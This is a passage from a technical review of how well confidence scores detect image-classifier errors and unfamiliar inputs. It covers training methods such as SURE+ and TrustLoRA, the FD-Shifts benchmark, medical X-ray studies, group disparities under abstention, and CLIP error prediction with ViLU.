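| Ordinary | 66.1% | 0.847 | 0.694 |
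| Correctness ranking loss | 67.9% | 0.858 | 0.710 |
| LogitNorm | 65.1% | 0.833 | 0.720 |
| Outlier exposure | 62.2% | 0.831 | 0.847 |

LogitNorm, which fixes the overall size of the logits during training, and outlier exposure both improved detection of new classes but worsened detection of errors. Zhu and others had earlier found the same on ordinary images for many popular OOD detection methods. Zhu and Zhang explain that training a network to separate familiar from unfamiliar images can bring its confidence in correct and incorrect predictions on familiar images closer together.

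Calibration methods can also make errors harder to detect. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that most popular calibration methods were useless or harmful for separating correct from incorrect predictions. Many of these methods counter overconfidence during training, and can lower the confidence of correct predictions along with that of errors.

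Their remedy, FMFP, looks for flat minima, which are settings of the network's weights where small changes barely increase the loss. It combines two existing techniques. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) shifts the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss fastest, then updates them to reduce the loss at that point. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights from several late stages of training. Experiments support the hypothesis that flatter minima make errors easier to detect. One plausible reason is that confident errors often depend on the exact weights, so a network that has to work well under many nearby settings becomes less confident in such errors.

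*OpenMix* (2023), from the same group, blends training images with outlier images and adds an extra class for the outliers. A blend that is 70% cat and 30% outlier is labeled 70% "cat" and 30% "outlier". The network therefore trains on many ambiguous images that fall between the known classes and the outliers, whereas outlier exposure adds only unblended outliers.

In Zhu and Zhang's test, OpenMix did far better than outlier exposure. On a mixture of mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images and images from new classes, AURC (multiplied by 1,000, as in the rest of this section) was 56.0 with ordinary training, 51.2 with outlier exposure, 50.3 with the ranking loss and 29.5 with OpenMix. Some of OpenMix's advantage may come from higher accuracy.

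### What goes into SURE and SURE+

SURE (2024) combines SAM, SWA, the correctness ranking loss, RegMixup and a cosine classifier, whose class scores depend on the angle between the feature vector and each class's weights. RegMixup blends pairs of training images and trains the network to divide its probability in the same proportions, such as 60% cat and 40% truck. It also trains on the unblended images, while the original Mixup trains only on the blends.

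Li and colleagues, who proposed double scoring, found that SURE's gains on ordinary errors did not reliably extend to new classes. Their revision, SURE+, drops the ranking loss and the cosine classifier and makes three other changes:

- **RegPixMix** adds a further training task on images mixed with textures. The label stays the same, so the network has to recognise a cat through heavy visual interference.
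- **F-SAM** replaces SAM. As well as the loss at the shifted weights, it counts the loss at the original ones, to avoid regularising too strongly.
- **An exponential moving average** of the weights replaces SWA. Because averaging the weights changes the features, SURE+ then runs the training images through the network once more to update the statistics that its normalisation layers use.

The table shows the effect of these changes, made one at a time, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Each row keeps the changes above it. The last two columns give AURC on test images mixed with near-OOD and far-OOD images, respectively, using the MSP in both roles.

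| Training | Accuracy | AURC, near-OOD | AURC, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3% | 202.4 | 367.6 |
| SURE | 80.6% | 199.1 | 393.3 |
| Drop the cosine classifier | 80.4% | 188.4 | 367.9 |
| Drop the ranking loss | 80.7% | 187.3 | 352.5 |
| Replace SWA with a moving average | 80.6% | 185.3 | 420.1 |
| Update normalisation statistics | 80.5% | 183.6 | 355.6 |
| Replace SAM with F-SAM | 80.8% | 181.9 | 368.0 |
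| Add RegPixMix (SURE+) | 81.7% | 173.5 | 314.0 |

SURE was 3 points more accurate than the ordinary network but had a higher (worse) AURC on the far-OOD mixture. Removing the cosine classifier eliminated that disadvantage. The moving average seriously worsened results on this mixture until the normalisation statistics were updated. Together, the changes other than RegPixMix left far-OOD performance about the same as with ordinary training, and adding RegPixMix then lowered AURC by 54.

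Li and colleagues' table only partly supports their conclusion that every component contributes meaningfully. F-SAM made the far-OOD result worse, and the effect of each change may depend on the order in which they were added. The ranking loss helped when Zhu and Zhang used it alone but added nothing here, perhaps because the other components already provided the same benefit.

### How much of the gain is accuracy

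Li and colleagues also report AURC on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images. The NAURC in the last column, calculated from their figures, removes most of the effect of accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | AURC | AURC of a perfect score | NAURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3% | 61.6 | 27.9 | 0.170 |
| CutMix | 77.8% | 68.7 | 26.7 | 0.215 |
| Mixup | 78.5% | 57.2 | 25.0 | 0.169 |
| RegMixup | 79.4% | 51.7 | 23.0 | 0.157 |
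| SURE | 80.6% | 44.6 | 20.3 | 0.140 |
| SURE+ | 81.7% | 39.4 | 18.0 | 0.130 |

If SURE+ had raised accuracy but left NAURC at 0.170, its AURC would have been about 46.0. Higher accuracy therefore accounts for roughly 16 of the 22 points by which AURC fell, and better ranking accounts for the other 6 or 7. Mixup's improvement came entirely from higher accuracy.

On the mixtures with new classes, higher accuracy explains less of the improvement. With perfect ranking, the rise in accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7% would lower AURC by 10 on either mixture. With random ranking, it would lower AURC by about 22 if half the images came from new classes, and by less if more did. AURC actually fell by 29 on the near-OOD mixture and 54 on the far-OOD one, so most of the far-OOD gain must come from better ranking. The AUROC for telling far-OOD images from ordinary ones also rose, from 0.793 to 0.830.

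CutMix pastes a patch of one training image onto another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. It raised accuracy by half a point but made errors harder to detect. The detection result on ordinary images is uncertain by itself because AURC varied widely across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 7.1. However, AURC also rose when the test set mixed ordinary images with OOD images, to 257.7 for near-OOD and 427.0 for far-OOD.

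CutMix did no such harm when Li and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv3, a large pretrained transformer, on ImageNet. NAURC was about 0.16, the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. SURE+ reduced it to 0.145 and raised accuracy from 86.9% to 88.5%, so accuracy again accounts for most of the fall in AURC, from 28.3 to 22.5. On the near-OOD mixture, PixMix with the Mahalanobis distance reached an AURC of 139.8, lower than SURE+ achieved with any OOD score tested (144.7, with ReAct).

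### Separate adapters for separate shifts

Zhu and Zhang's own method, TrustLoRA, trains for covariate shift and new classes separately and then combines the results. It freezes a trained classifier and adds a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small correction to each weight matrix:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, so together they have far fewer parameters than $W$. TrustLoRA fixes $A$ at random values and trains only $B$. For ResNet-18, the adapters have 0.25 million parameters, compared with 10.9 million in the network.

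TrustLoRA trains two adapters. One learns from AugMix, which distorts images in several ways and trains the network to give similar outputs for the original and the distorted copies. The other learns from outlier exposure. TrustLoRA takes a weighted average of the two adapters' corrections, and the operator can change the weight without further training.

| Training, mildly corrupted CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | Error AUROC | New-class AUROC | AURC, mixture |
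|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.1% | 0.847 | 0.694 | 163.7 |
| AugMix adapter | 70.5% | 0.845 | 0.754 | 141.2 |
| Outlier exposure adapter | 64.0% | 0.837 | 0.824 | 147.4 |
| TrustLoRA | 70.3% | 0.840 | 0.835 | 129.6 |

On CIFAR-100, the combined network kept nearly all of AugMix's accuracy and detected new classes slightly better than outlier exposure alone. TrustLoRA thus reduced errors on corrupted images and improved detection of new classes, but its error AUROC was no better than with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the error AUROC rose from 0.886 to 0.914.

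TrustLoRA's advantage over other training methods grew as the corruption became more severe. On CIFAR-10, its AURC was 28.7 at the mildest level, close to OpenMix's 29.5 and SURE's 31.3. At the third level, it was 56.6, compared with 66.9 for OpenMix and 68.3 for SURE. TrustLoRA's use of AugMix, which trains the network on distorted images, may explain much of this.

Zhu and Zhang argue that training for both goals at once creates a conflict, because one pulls altered images of known classes towards their class centres and the other pushes unfamiliar images away. Their evidence is mixed. On CIFAR-100, separate adapters had a better AURC than joint training of the whole network at the mildest corruption level (129.6 against 138.9, where lower is better), but a worse one at the next level (149.1 against 142.7). On uncorrupted CIFAR-100 images, TrustLoRA detected errors slightly less well than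 the original network, and adding a third adapter trained for flat minima recovered the lost performance.

### Which training regimes give good rankings

Most of these experiments compare a few small networks, but *What Can we Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* examined 523 published ImageNet classifiers, mainly with the MSP. To isolate the effect of a training method, it compared pairs of networks that differed only in that method.

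Knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to imitate the outputs of another network (its teacher), improved the error AUROC most, ahead of adversarial training and pretraining on a larger dataset. It usually helped even when the teacher ranked errors badly. In one set of experiments, pruned networks that learned from their unpruned originals ranked errors better than the originals did. The study did not establish why, but part of the reason may be that a teacher's outputs indicate which images are ambiguous, information that ordinary labels lack.

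Some vision transformers did better than every other kind of network. One was 99% accurate at 47% coverage, while EfficientNet-V2-XL, the network with the worst error AUROC, did not reach 95% at any coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% accuracy at all coverages below 50% without pretraining, so a large amount of training data was not necessary. Its use of SAM fits the flat-minima hypothesis, but the study compared the transformers' training settings and found no clear reason why some did so well.

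Differences in MSP performance can also exaggerate the effect of training. Some training regimes may do worse only because their logits are badly scaled, which Cattelan and Silva's normalisation can fix with less compute than retraining.

### Accuracy and the detection of new classes

Training a network to be more accurate does not reliably improve out-of-distribution (OOD) detection either. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers, all ResNet-50s that differed only in training. Among networks with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level reached by the original training recipe, more accurate networks tended to allow better OOD detection, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Many of these networks were adversarially trained, which lowers accuracy. Above 76.2%, the correlation was −0.08, too weak for accuracy to be a useful predictor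 of OOD detection.

Training recipes that use Mixup or CutMix can compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, which makes ID and OOD images overlap more. This particularly hurts detectors such as ReAct, which rely on activation patterns typical of ordinary training. The specific pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in OOD AUROC, more than either did alone. A designer who adopts a new training recipe should therefore retest the OOD detector.

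Whether better OOD detection also helps find errors on ID images depends on the detector. Across the 56 networks, the average AUROC for detecting these errors was 0.848 for the MSP, 0.632 for the kNN distance and 0.500 for Gram. Gram separated new classes from correctly and incorrectly classified ID images equally well, with an AUROC of 0.897 in both cases, so its scores did not show which ID predictions were wrong.

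## How well do the scores hold up across different kinds of shift?

Most experiments so far have tested only one or two kinds of shift. FD-Shifts, a 2023 benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, tests the same scores on ordinary images, corrupted images, new subgroups, new sites and new classes. Later studies have added newer scores and metrics but usually cover fewer kinds of shift.

### The FD-Shifts benchmark

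The benchmark has six training datasets and six test conditions:

| Condition | Test images |
|---|---|
| No shift | Held-out images from the training distribution |
| Corruption | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images with 15 kinds of corruption at five severities |
| New subgroups | Objects or animals that belong to a known class but are of a kind missing from training. They come from BREEDS, which sorts ImageNet images into 13 broad classes, and from the broader groups of CIFAR-100 |
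| New site or camera | Tissue scans from another hospital (CAMELYON-17) and animal photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam) |
| Near-OOD classes | CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier and the reverse, and classes held out of the house-number and animal datasets |
| Far-OOD classes | Images from an unrelated dataset, such as house numbers for a CIFAR-10 classifier |

In the new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues left out the in-distribution (ID) images that the classifier got wrong. Accuracy still affects the result, because a less accurate classifier has more ID images removed, so new-class images make up a larger share of those that remain.

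They compared 12 scores on convolutional networks. The table gives AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for five of the scores in some of the tests. Tiny ImageNet consists of shrunken ImageNet photographs.

| Test | MSP | MSP averaged over dropout runs | Maximum logit | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift, CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 6.38 | 5.32 | 5.39 |
| No shift, animals | 62.3 | 52.6 | 90.2 | 143 | 101 |
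| No shift, tissue scans | 10.1 | 6.93 | 10.1 | 5.04 | 4.08 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 93.0 | 81.4 | 94.0 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| New subgroups, BREEDS | 175 | 173 | 188 | 176 | 185 |
| New hospital, tissue scans | 143 | 151 | 143 | 132 | 218 |
| New cameras, animals | 69.5 | 65.9 | 87.8 | 144 | 88.8 |
| Near-OOD, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 | 312 | 311 | 318 | 321 | 325 |
| Far-OOD, CIFAR-100 with Tiny ImageNet | 321 | 318 | 270 | 285 | 291 |
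| Far-OOD, CIFAR-100 with house numbers | 533 | 546 | 544 | 552 | 520 |

No score beat the MSP across all the tests. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that the MSP, from one run or averaged over dropout runs, was the best score or close to it in every test except those with new classes. The tissue scans fit this conclusion less well. On scans from the familiar hospitals, ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers had half the MSP's AURC or less. At the new hospital, Deep Gamblers did much worse than the MSP, while ConfidNet did slightly better. On animal photographs, however, ConfidNet's AURC was more than twice the MSP's.

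The maximum logit's large gain on Tiny ImageNet may come more from the networks than from the score. Jaeger and colleagues used validation data to decide, for each score separately, whether to train with dropout, and the CIFAR-100 networks used for the maximum logit were less accurate than those used for the MSP (73.3% against 75.1%). Entropy, a softmax score like the MSP, was computed from networks that also had 73.3% accuracy. Its AURC on this test was 289, more than half of the way from the MSP's 321 to the maximum logit's 270.

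The benchmark also compared two uncertainty scores from Monte Carlo dropout on a CIFAR-10 classifier that was given images of house numbers. Mutual information, which reflects disagreement between the runs, had an AURC of 453, worse than the 429 for the average entropy of the separate runs (lower is better). This contradicts the common belief that mutual information should be good at detecting new classes, because no training data has pushed the runs to agree on them, while average entropy is supposed to measure ambiguity in familiar images.

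### Vision transformers and the Mahalanobis distance

Jaeger and colleagues repeated the tests on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and added the Mahalanobis distance, then the leading out-of-distribution (OOD) detector for such networks.

| Test | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| No shift, CIFAR-100 | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New subgroups, BREEDS | 105 | 159 |
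| New hospital, tissue scans | 62.5 | 95.1 |
| New cameras, animals | 70.6 | 170 |
| Near-OOD, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| Far-OOD, CIFAR-100 with Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| Far-OOD, CIFAR-100 with house numbers | 456 | 470 |

The distance score helped with most new classes but made results worse everywhere else. An operator who chose it for its OOD results would accept many more wrong predictions on new subgroups and at new sites.

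Changing the network usually mattered more than changing the score. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the MSP had an AURC of 93.0 on the convolutional network and 9.77 on the transformer, mostly because the transformer was more accurate (93.2% versus 72.8%). The comparison on BREEDS makes the transformer look better than it is, because BREEDS consists of ImageNet images and the transformer's pretraining probably included the "new" subgroups.

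Rounding can also hurt the MSP when a network is very confident. Computers usually store softmax probabilities in 32 bits, which rounds values extremely close to 1 to exactly 1, so many predictions tie. On the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits lowered the MSP's AURC from 3.48 to 0.95 and raised its error AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949. Jaeger and colleagues used 64 bits throughout. Studies that compute the MSP in 32 bits may be comparing new scores with a needlessly weak baseline.

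### Lower accuracy and weaker ranking

A shift can worsen the risk-coverage curve by raising the error rate at full coverage, where the curve ends. It can also weaken the ranking, so selective risk falls more slowly as the classifier abstains more often.

The formula that Traub and colleagues derived for AUGRC can separate the two effects. The table applies it to the accuracy and error AUROC that Jaeger and colleagues report for the MSP on convolutional networks. AUGRC values are multiplied by 1,000, and the middle AUGRC column shows what the value would have been if accuracy had changed but the error AUROC had not.

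| Shift | Accuracy | Error AUROC | AUGRC before | AUGRC, accuracy change only | AUGRC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption, CIFAR-10 | 94.3% → 72.8% | 0.937 → 0.865 | 5 | 49 | 64 |
| New subgroups, BREEDS | 92.7% → 63.6% | 0.938 → 0.780 | 7 | 81 | 117 |
| New hospital, tissue scans | 94.0% → 73.9% | 0.892 → 0.712 | 8 | 55 | 90 |
| New cameras, animals | 76.2% → 73.2% | 0.891 → 0.903 | 48 | 57 | 55 |

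At the new hospital, lower accuracy alone would have raised AUGRC from 8 to 55, and weaker ranking added another 35. The new camera locations barely changed accuracy and slightly improved ranking. New classes lower accuracy by definition, but the resulting errors can be easier to find than ordinary ones. For the CIFAR-10 networks, MSP had an AUROC of 0.937 on ordinary errors, 0.958 on house numbers and 0.969 on Tiny ImageNet.

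A combined metric such as AURC or AUGRC is useful for choosing between whole systems, but it doesn't show whether a shift has lowered the classifier's accuracy, made the confidence score worse at ranking errors, or both. A better score can repair only the ranking, so lower accuracy calls for a more robust classifier. Studies of shift should therefore also report accuracy and error AUROC separately.

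Results on familiar data may not reveal either problem in advance. Jaeger and colleagues trained two versions of the transformer on tissue scans, one for ordinary use and one for Monte Carlo dropout, and both were 99.6% accurate on scans from the familiar hospitals. At the new hospital, the ordinary version had an accuracy of 83.4% and an error AUROC of 0.786, while the dropout version had an accuracy of 60.5% and an error AUROC of 0.644. The two versions also had different learning rates, so dropout may not have caused the difference.

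### What later comparisons changed

Traub and colleagues rescored the convolutional networks with AUGRC in 2024 and still found no score that consistently beat the MSP. Averaging the MSP over dropout runs improved its results in most tests.

Neither study included the confidence margin, normalised logits or the combined scores that came later. Cattelan and Silva's repairs, CANARY and double scoring have since improved on the MSP under shift, so the 2023 result no longer supports the claim that nothing beats the MSP. But CANARY's small gains suggest that the MSP is still hard to beat by much when it already ranks errors well.

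*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, first released in November 2025, used the FD-Shifts protocol to test which kind of score suits which network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 22 scores on convolutional networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned vision transformers. Their training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the 20 broader groups of CIFAR-100, and Tiny ImageNet.

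The tests with new classes used six collections of scenes, house numbers and textures. A clustering algorithm sorted the collections into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training images in CLIP's feature space. House numbers fell in the middle group for CIFAR networks and the far group for Tiny ImageNet networks. "Near" is relative here, since most other studies would count scenes and textures as far-OOD for a CIFAR classifier.

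Many scores performed about equally well, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used statistical tests on the rankings to group the best score with those they could not distinguish from it. The table shows which scores appeared most often in these top groups.

| Errors to detect | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ID errors | Scores based on class probabilities, including the MSP | Scores based on class probabilities, including the MSP |
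| Near group | Energy and maximum logit | No consistent winner |
| Middle group | CTM, fDBD and energy | Reconstruction error |
| Far group | CTM, fDBD and NNGuide | Residual, ViM and pNML |

CTM compares the direction of a feature vector with the directions of the class centres, and NNGuide uses the nearest training examples. Reconstruction error measures how poorly a feature vector fits the main patterns in the training features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier call energy and the maximum logit "margin-based", but their 22 scores did not include the gap between the two largest logits.

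The differences between networks have been linked to neural collapse, in which the feature vectors of each class bunch tightly around their centre and the final layer's weights for that class point in the same direction as the centre. Scores based on distances to class centres or decision boundaries work well when collapse is strong. The convolutional networks were much more collapsed than the transformers. The transformers' features keep more of the variation learned in pretraining, and scores that model this variation worked better on them.

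If collapse determines which scores work, an operator could measure it on the training data and choose a score without any OOD examples. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a simple model to do this on VGG-13 convolutional networks and applied it to ResNet-18 ones. The model shortlisted about eight of the 22 scores for each network. For the middle group of new classes, the best shortlisted score's AUGRC was on average 0.88 worse than that of the best of all 22, compared with 3.56 worse for always using CTM, the best fixed choice.

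That comparison favours the shortlist, because an operator would still have to pick one of the eight scores without knowing which was best. Random shortlists of the same size had a loss of only 1.38, so most of the improvement over CTM came from having several scores to choose from. On 47 ImageNet networks and on the fine-tuned transformers, the recommended shortlists were no better than random ones.

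Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge this limit and several others. The link between collapse and the winning scores is a correlation, the grouping of shifts depends on CLIP, and the main experiments use small images. At least one result changes with scale. A version of the Mahalanobis distance that first normalises the features rarely reached the top groups on the small datasets but was the best single score in 34% of the ImageNet tests, more than any other. The study includes no corruptions, new subgroups or new sites, so its advice for choosing a score covers only ordinary errors and new classes.

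### Medical images

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tested nine scores on six kinds of medical image: colon tissue, kidney cells, CT slices of organs, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. None of the other scores, which included DOCTOR, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles, TrustScore and ConfidNet, consistently beat the MSP.

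Bernhardt and colleagues judged the scores by how well they ranked errors. They avoided risk-coverage curves, which would also have rewarded ensembles for their higher accuracy. An ensemble may therefore still be the safer system overall, despite their result. They set out to study ordinary errors, not shift, although the colon images used for testing came from different clinical centres than the training images.

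In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) tested scores on shifted medical images and again found none that beat the MSP across all sources of error. As with everyday photographs, the results differ when the task is to detect unfamiliar images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that feature-based scores do best on OpenMIBOOD, a medical benchmark for OOD detection.

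### A chest X-ray classifier at two new hospitals

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers, a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer, on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They tested both there and at three new hospitals, Stanford Hospital and two in Hanoi.

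For each X-ray, the networks decided separately whether to flag each of up to 12 findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Chapagai and colleagues tried to identify which flags were wrong. Their main confidence score was the margin, the distance between a finding's logit and the threshold for flagging it. They compared it with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. Hospitals may show doctors these maps in the hope that they will notice when a network has relied on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues scored each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest.

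| Test site | Correct flags, DenseNet | Error AUROC, margin, DenseNet | Error AUROC, saliency, DenseNet | Error AUROC, saliency, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 35.8% | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.524 |
| Stanford | 52.9% | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.536 |
| Hanoi | 43.4% | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.522 |

The transformer's margin had an AUROC of 0.660 at NIH and between 0.646 and 0.685 at the other sites. It was therefore weak at ranking errors everywhere, but about as good at the new hospitals as at NIH. Comparisons between sites need some caution because software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, while panels of radiologists labelled the external images. Some of the "errors" at NIH are probably correct predictions with wrong labels.

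The thresholds for flagging findings transferred much less well than the rankings. DenseNet detected 0.8% of edema (fluid in the lungs) cases at Stanford, compared with 42.4% at NIH. It still usually ranked patients with edema above those without it, with an AUROC above 0.82, so a new threshold could have recovered many of the missed cases.

Saliency barely helped detect wrong flags. Using NIH data, Chapagai and colleagues fitted a model that combined the margin with how much the prediction changed on altered copies of the image, then added the saliency score. This raised the transformer's error AUROC by less than 0.005 at every site and lowered DenseNet's by 0.009 at Stanford and 0.023 in Hanoi.

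The loss in Hanoi occurred because the model had learned at NIH to treat flags whose maps concentrated more on the chest as more likely to be wrong. At NIH, these flags were slightly more often wrong after accounting for the other scores, but in Hanoi they were more often right. A combination of scores can therefore do worse than one of its parts when a shift reverses the relation between a score and the errors. Even a model fitted on local labels did not reliably detect more wrong flags with saliency than without it.

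The margin was more useful in practice than the concentration of the map. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced that share to 42.1%, while keeping only the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50.3%.

Saliency helped detect missed findings only when Chapagai and colleagues refitted the model with local labels at Stanford. Adding it then raised the AUROC by 0.030 for DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer. A hospital would have to label its own images to get this benefit, and the relation between saliency and missed findings might not hold at another hospital.

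### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

Good average results can hide poor ones for part of the population. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that rely on misleading cues, including one that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so the classifier can learn to look for tubes and miss patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients most need a diagnosis because their condition may be untreated.

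On all five of the study's datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, average accuracy rose as the classifier abstained more, but the least accurate group benefited less or not at all. On the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. When the task was to classify celebrity photographs by hair colour, the least accurate group's accuracy fell as coverage fell. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results to softmax confidence.

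Jones and colleagues explain this with a signed confidence, which is the classifier's confidence if the prediction is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. Abstaining removes the predictions closest to zero. If most of a group's values lie well above zero, the errors are mainly near zero and abstaining removes them. If most lie below zero, abstaining mainly removes correct predictions and leaves the confident errors.

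Suppose the signed confidence in each of three groups follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier abstains when its confidence is below 1:

| Group's average signed confidence | Accuracy without abstaining | Accuracy after abstaining | Share of inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93% | 99% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 82% | 38% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetric distributions with a suitable shape, a group's accuracy at full coverage determines whether its accuracy steadily rises or falls as the classifier abstains more. The threshold in this example is 50%.

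The accuracy gap between the first two groups narrows from 24 points to 17, partly because the first group has little room to improve, so the raw gap can be misleading. Jones and colleagues therefore compare each classifier with an imaginary one that accepts the same total numbers of correct and wrong predictions, but chooses them without regard to group. If the first group makes up 90% of the inputs and the second 10%, the imaginary classifier would be right on about 92% of the inputs it accepts from the second group, ten points more than the real one. In their experiments, the real classifiers also did substantially worse than the imaginary ones on the worst group.

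This matters under distribution shift because the groups may become more or less common. A hospital that sees more untreated patients would have more X-rays with fluid and no tube, so average results from another hospital would be weak evidence of how safe abstention is there. Measuring selective risk and coverage for each group would reveal the problem before such a shift.

Jones and colleagues reduced the disparities with group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss on the worst-performing group. It made accuracy similar across groups at full coverage, and abstaining then improved accuracy in every group. The method requires a group label for each training example, and these labels are not always available.

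## Do the methods work for vision-language and language models?

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet can only choose among its 1,000 classes. With a vision-language model such as CLIP, the operator writes the class list as text and can change it for each image. Some language models accept a whole question. Confidence scores still apply to these models, but which predictions are wrong depends partly on the operator's wording.

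### Zero-shot classification with CLIP

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for text. It learned from images and captions collected from the web, in training that made the vectors of matching pairs more similar. To build a classifier, the operator writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula for the class probabilities. If $v$ is the image's vector and $t_k$ the vector of the phrase for class $k$,

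$$p_k = \frac{e^{\cos(v,\,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\cos(v,\,t_j)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature that CLIP learned in training. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. The largest probability is the MSP, which papers on vision-language models call maximum concept matching (MCM).

Suppose an image has similarities of 0.30 to "husky", 0.27 to "wolf" and 0.20 to "cat". With a temperature of 0.01, the MSP is 0.95. A temperature of 1 would give nearly equal probabilities, which probably caused SIRC's failure on CLIP. If the operator deletes "wolf" from the list, the MSP for the same image rises to almost 1, even if the image shows a wolf and every remaining label is wrong.

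Even on the same images, results can depend heavily on the class names. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) replaced ImageNet's 1,000 labels with 548 broader ones, and then with 299 broader still. CLIP's accuracy was only 32.5% with the first list and 19.2% with the second, although fewer classes should make the task easier. The error AUROC of its MSP was 0.718 and 0.679, respectively. One possible reason is that captions rarely use such general terms.

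### What "in-distribution" means for CLIP

For an ordinary classifier, the labelled training set determines which inputs are ID. CLIP's training data cover a much wider range of images, and outsiders usually cannot check what they contain. Sketches of cats may be as well represented there as photographs. A class that is new to an ImageNet classifier may appear thousands of times in CLIP's training data, and the operator can add its name to the list of candidate class names. New-class shift then means only that the right name is missing from that list.

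Correctness is a more natural target for CLIP's confidence score, because checking it requires only an image, a class list and the right answer.

A change in appearance can still cause errors. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested a CLIP network on fruit and vegetables in unusual colours. Accuracy fell from 81.0% on ordinary photographs to 51.3% on the colour variants. CLIP tended to confuse a yellow eggplant, for example, with yellow things like lemons.

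Serious failures can also occur without any shift. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested CLIP on photographs of 196 kinds of car, with calibration and test images from the same dataset. CLIP returned a set of possible answers for each photograph. These sets contained the right answer for 90% of all photographs but only 18% of those from the worst class. Differences in difficulty between classes were enough to cause this failure, so a check for unfamiliar images might not have found it.

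### ViLU: learning errors from images and class names

The MSP can be high for a wrong answer when two classes have similar names or appearances. Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), in *ViLU*, give the example of an American Eskimo dog that CLIP confidently labels "Siberian husky". Their method trains a small network to predict CLIP's errors without changing CLIP. It receives three vectors:

- the image's vector
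- the text vector of the predicted class
- a weighted average of the text vectors of all the classes on the list, with weights that depend on the image

The third vector gives the network information about which alternatives were available. A learned attention step computes the weights for a list of any length.

ViLU trains on labelled images, including ones that CLIP gets wrong. Its output $\hat y$ is the predicted probability of an error, and its target $y$ is 1 if CLIP was wrong and 0 if it was right. For each image, the loss is

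$$-\left[w\,y\log \hat y + (1-y)\log(1-\hat y)\right], \qquad w = \log\left(1 + \frac{\text{number correct}}{\text{number wrong}}\right).$$

The weight $w$ compensates for having few errors to train on. If CLIP is right on 80% of a batch of images, each error counts about 1.6 times as much as each correct prediction. Training the network to predict whether CLIP is right worked better than training it to predict the size of CLIP's loss, the approach several earlier methods took.

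Lafon and colleagues tested ViLU on 13 datasets, including everyday objects, flowers, aircraft and satellite images. It beat the MSP and every other score they tried on every dataset. On ImageNet, it raised error AUROC from 0.808 with the MSP to 0.895. Averaged over the datasets, the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate fell from 70.6% to 29.9%.

The next table shows which vectors helped. CC12M is a collection of web images with captions. In the CC12M test, CLIP had to match each image to one of 1,024 captions, and the captions changed with every batch.

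| What the error predictor receives | Error AUROC, ImageNet | Error AUROC, CC12M |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, no error predictor | 0.808 | 0.888 |
| Image | 0.787 | 0.740 |
| Image and predicted class | 0.888 | 0.889 |
| Image and weighted average of all classes | 0.861 | 0.936 |
| All three | 0.895 | 0.952 |

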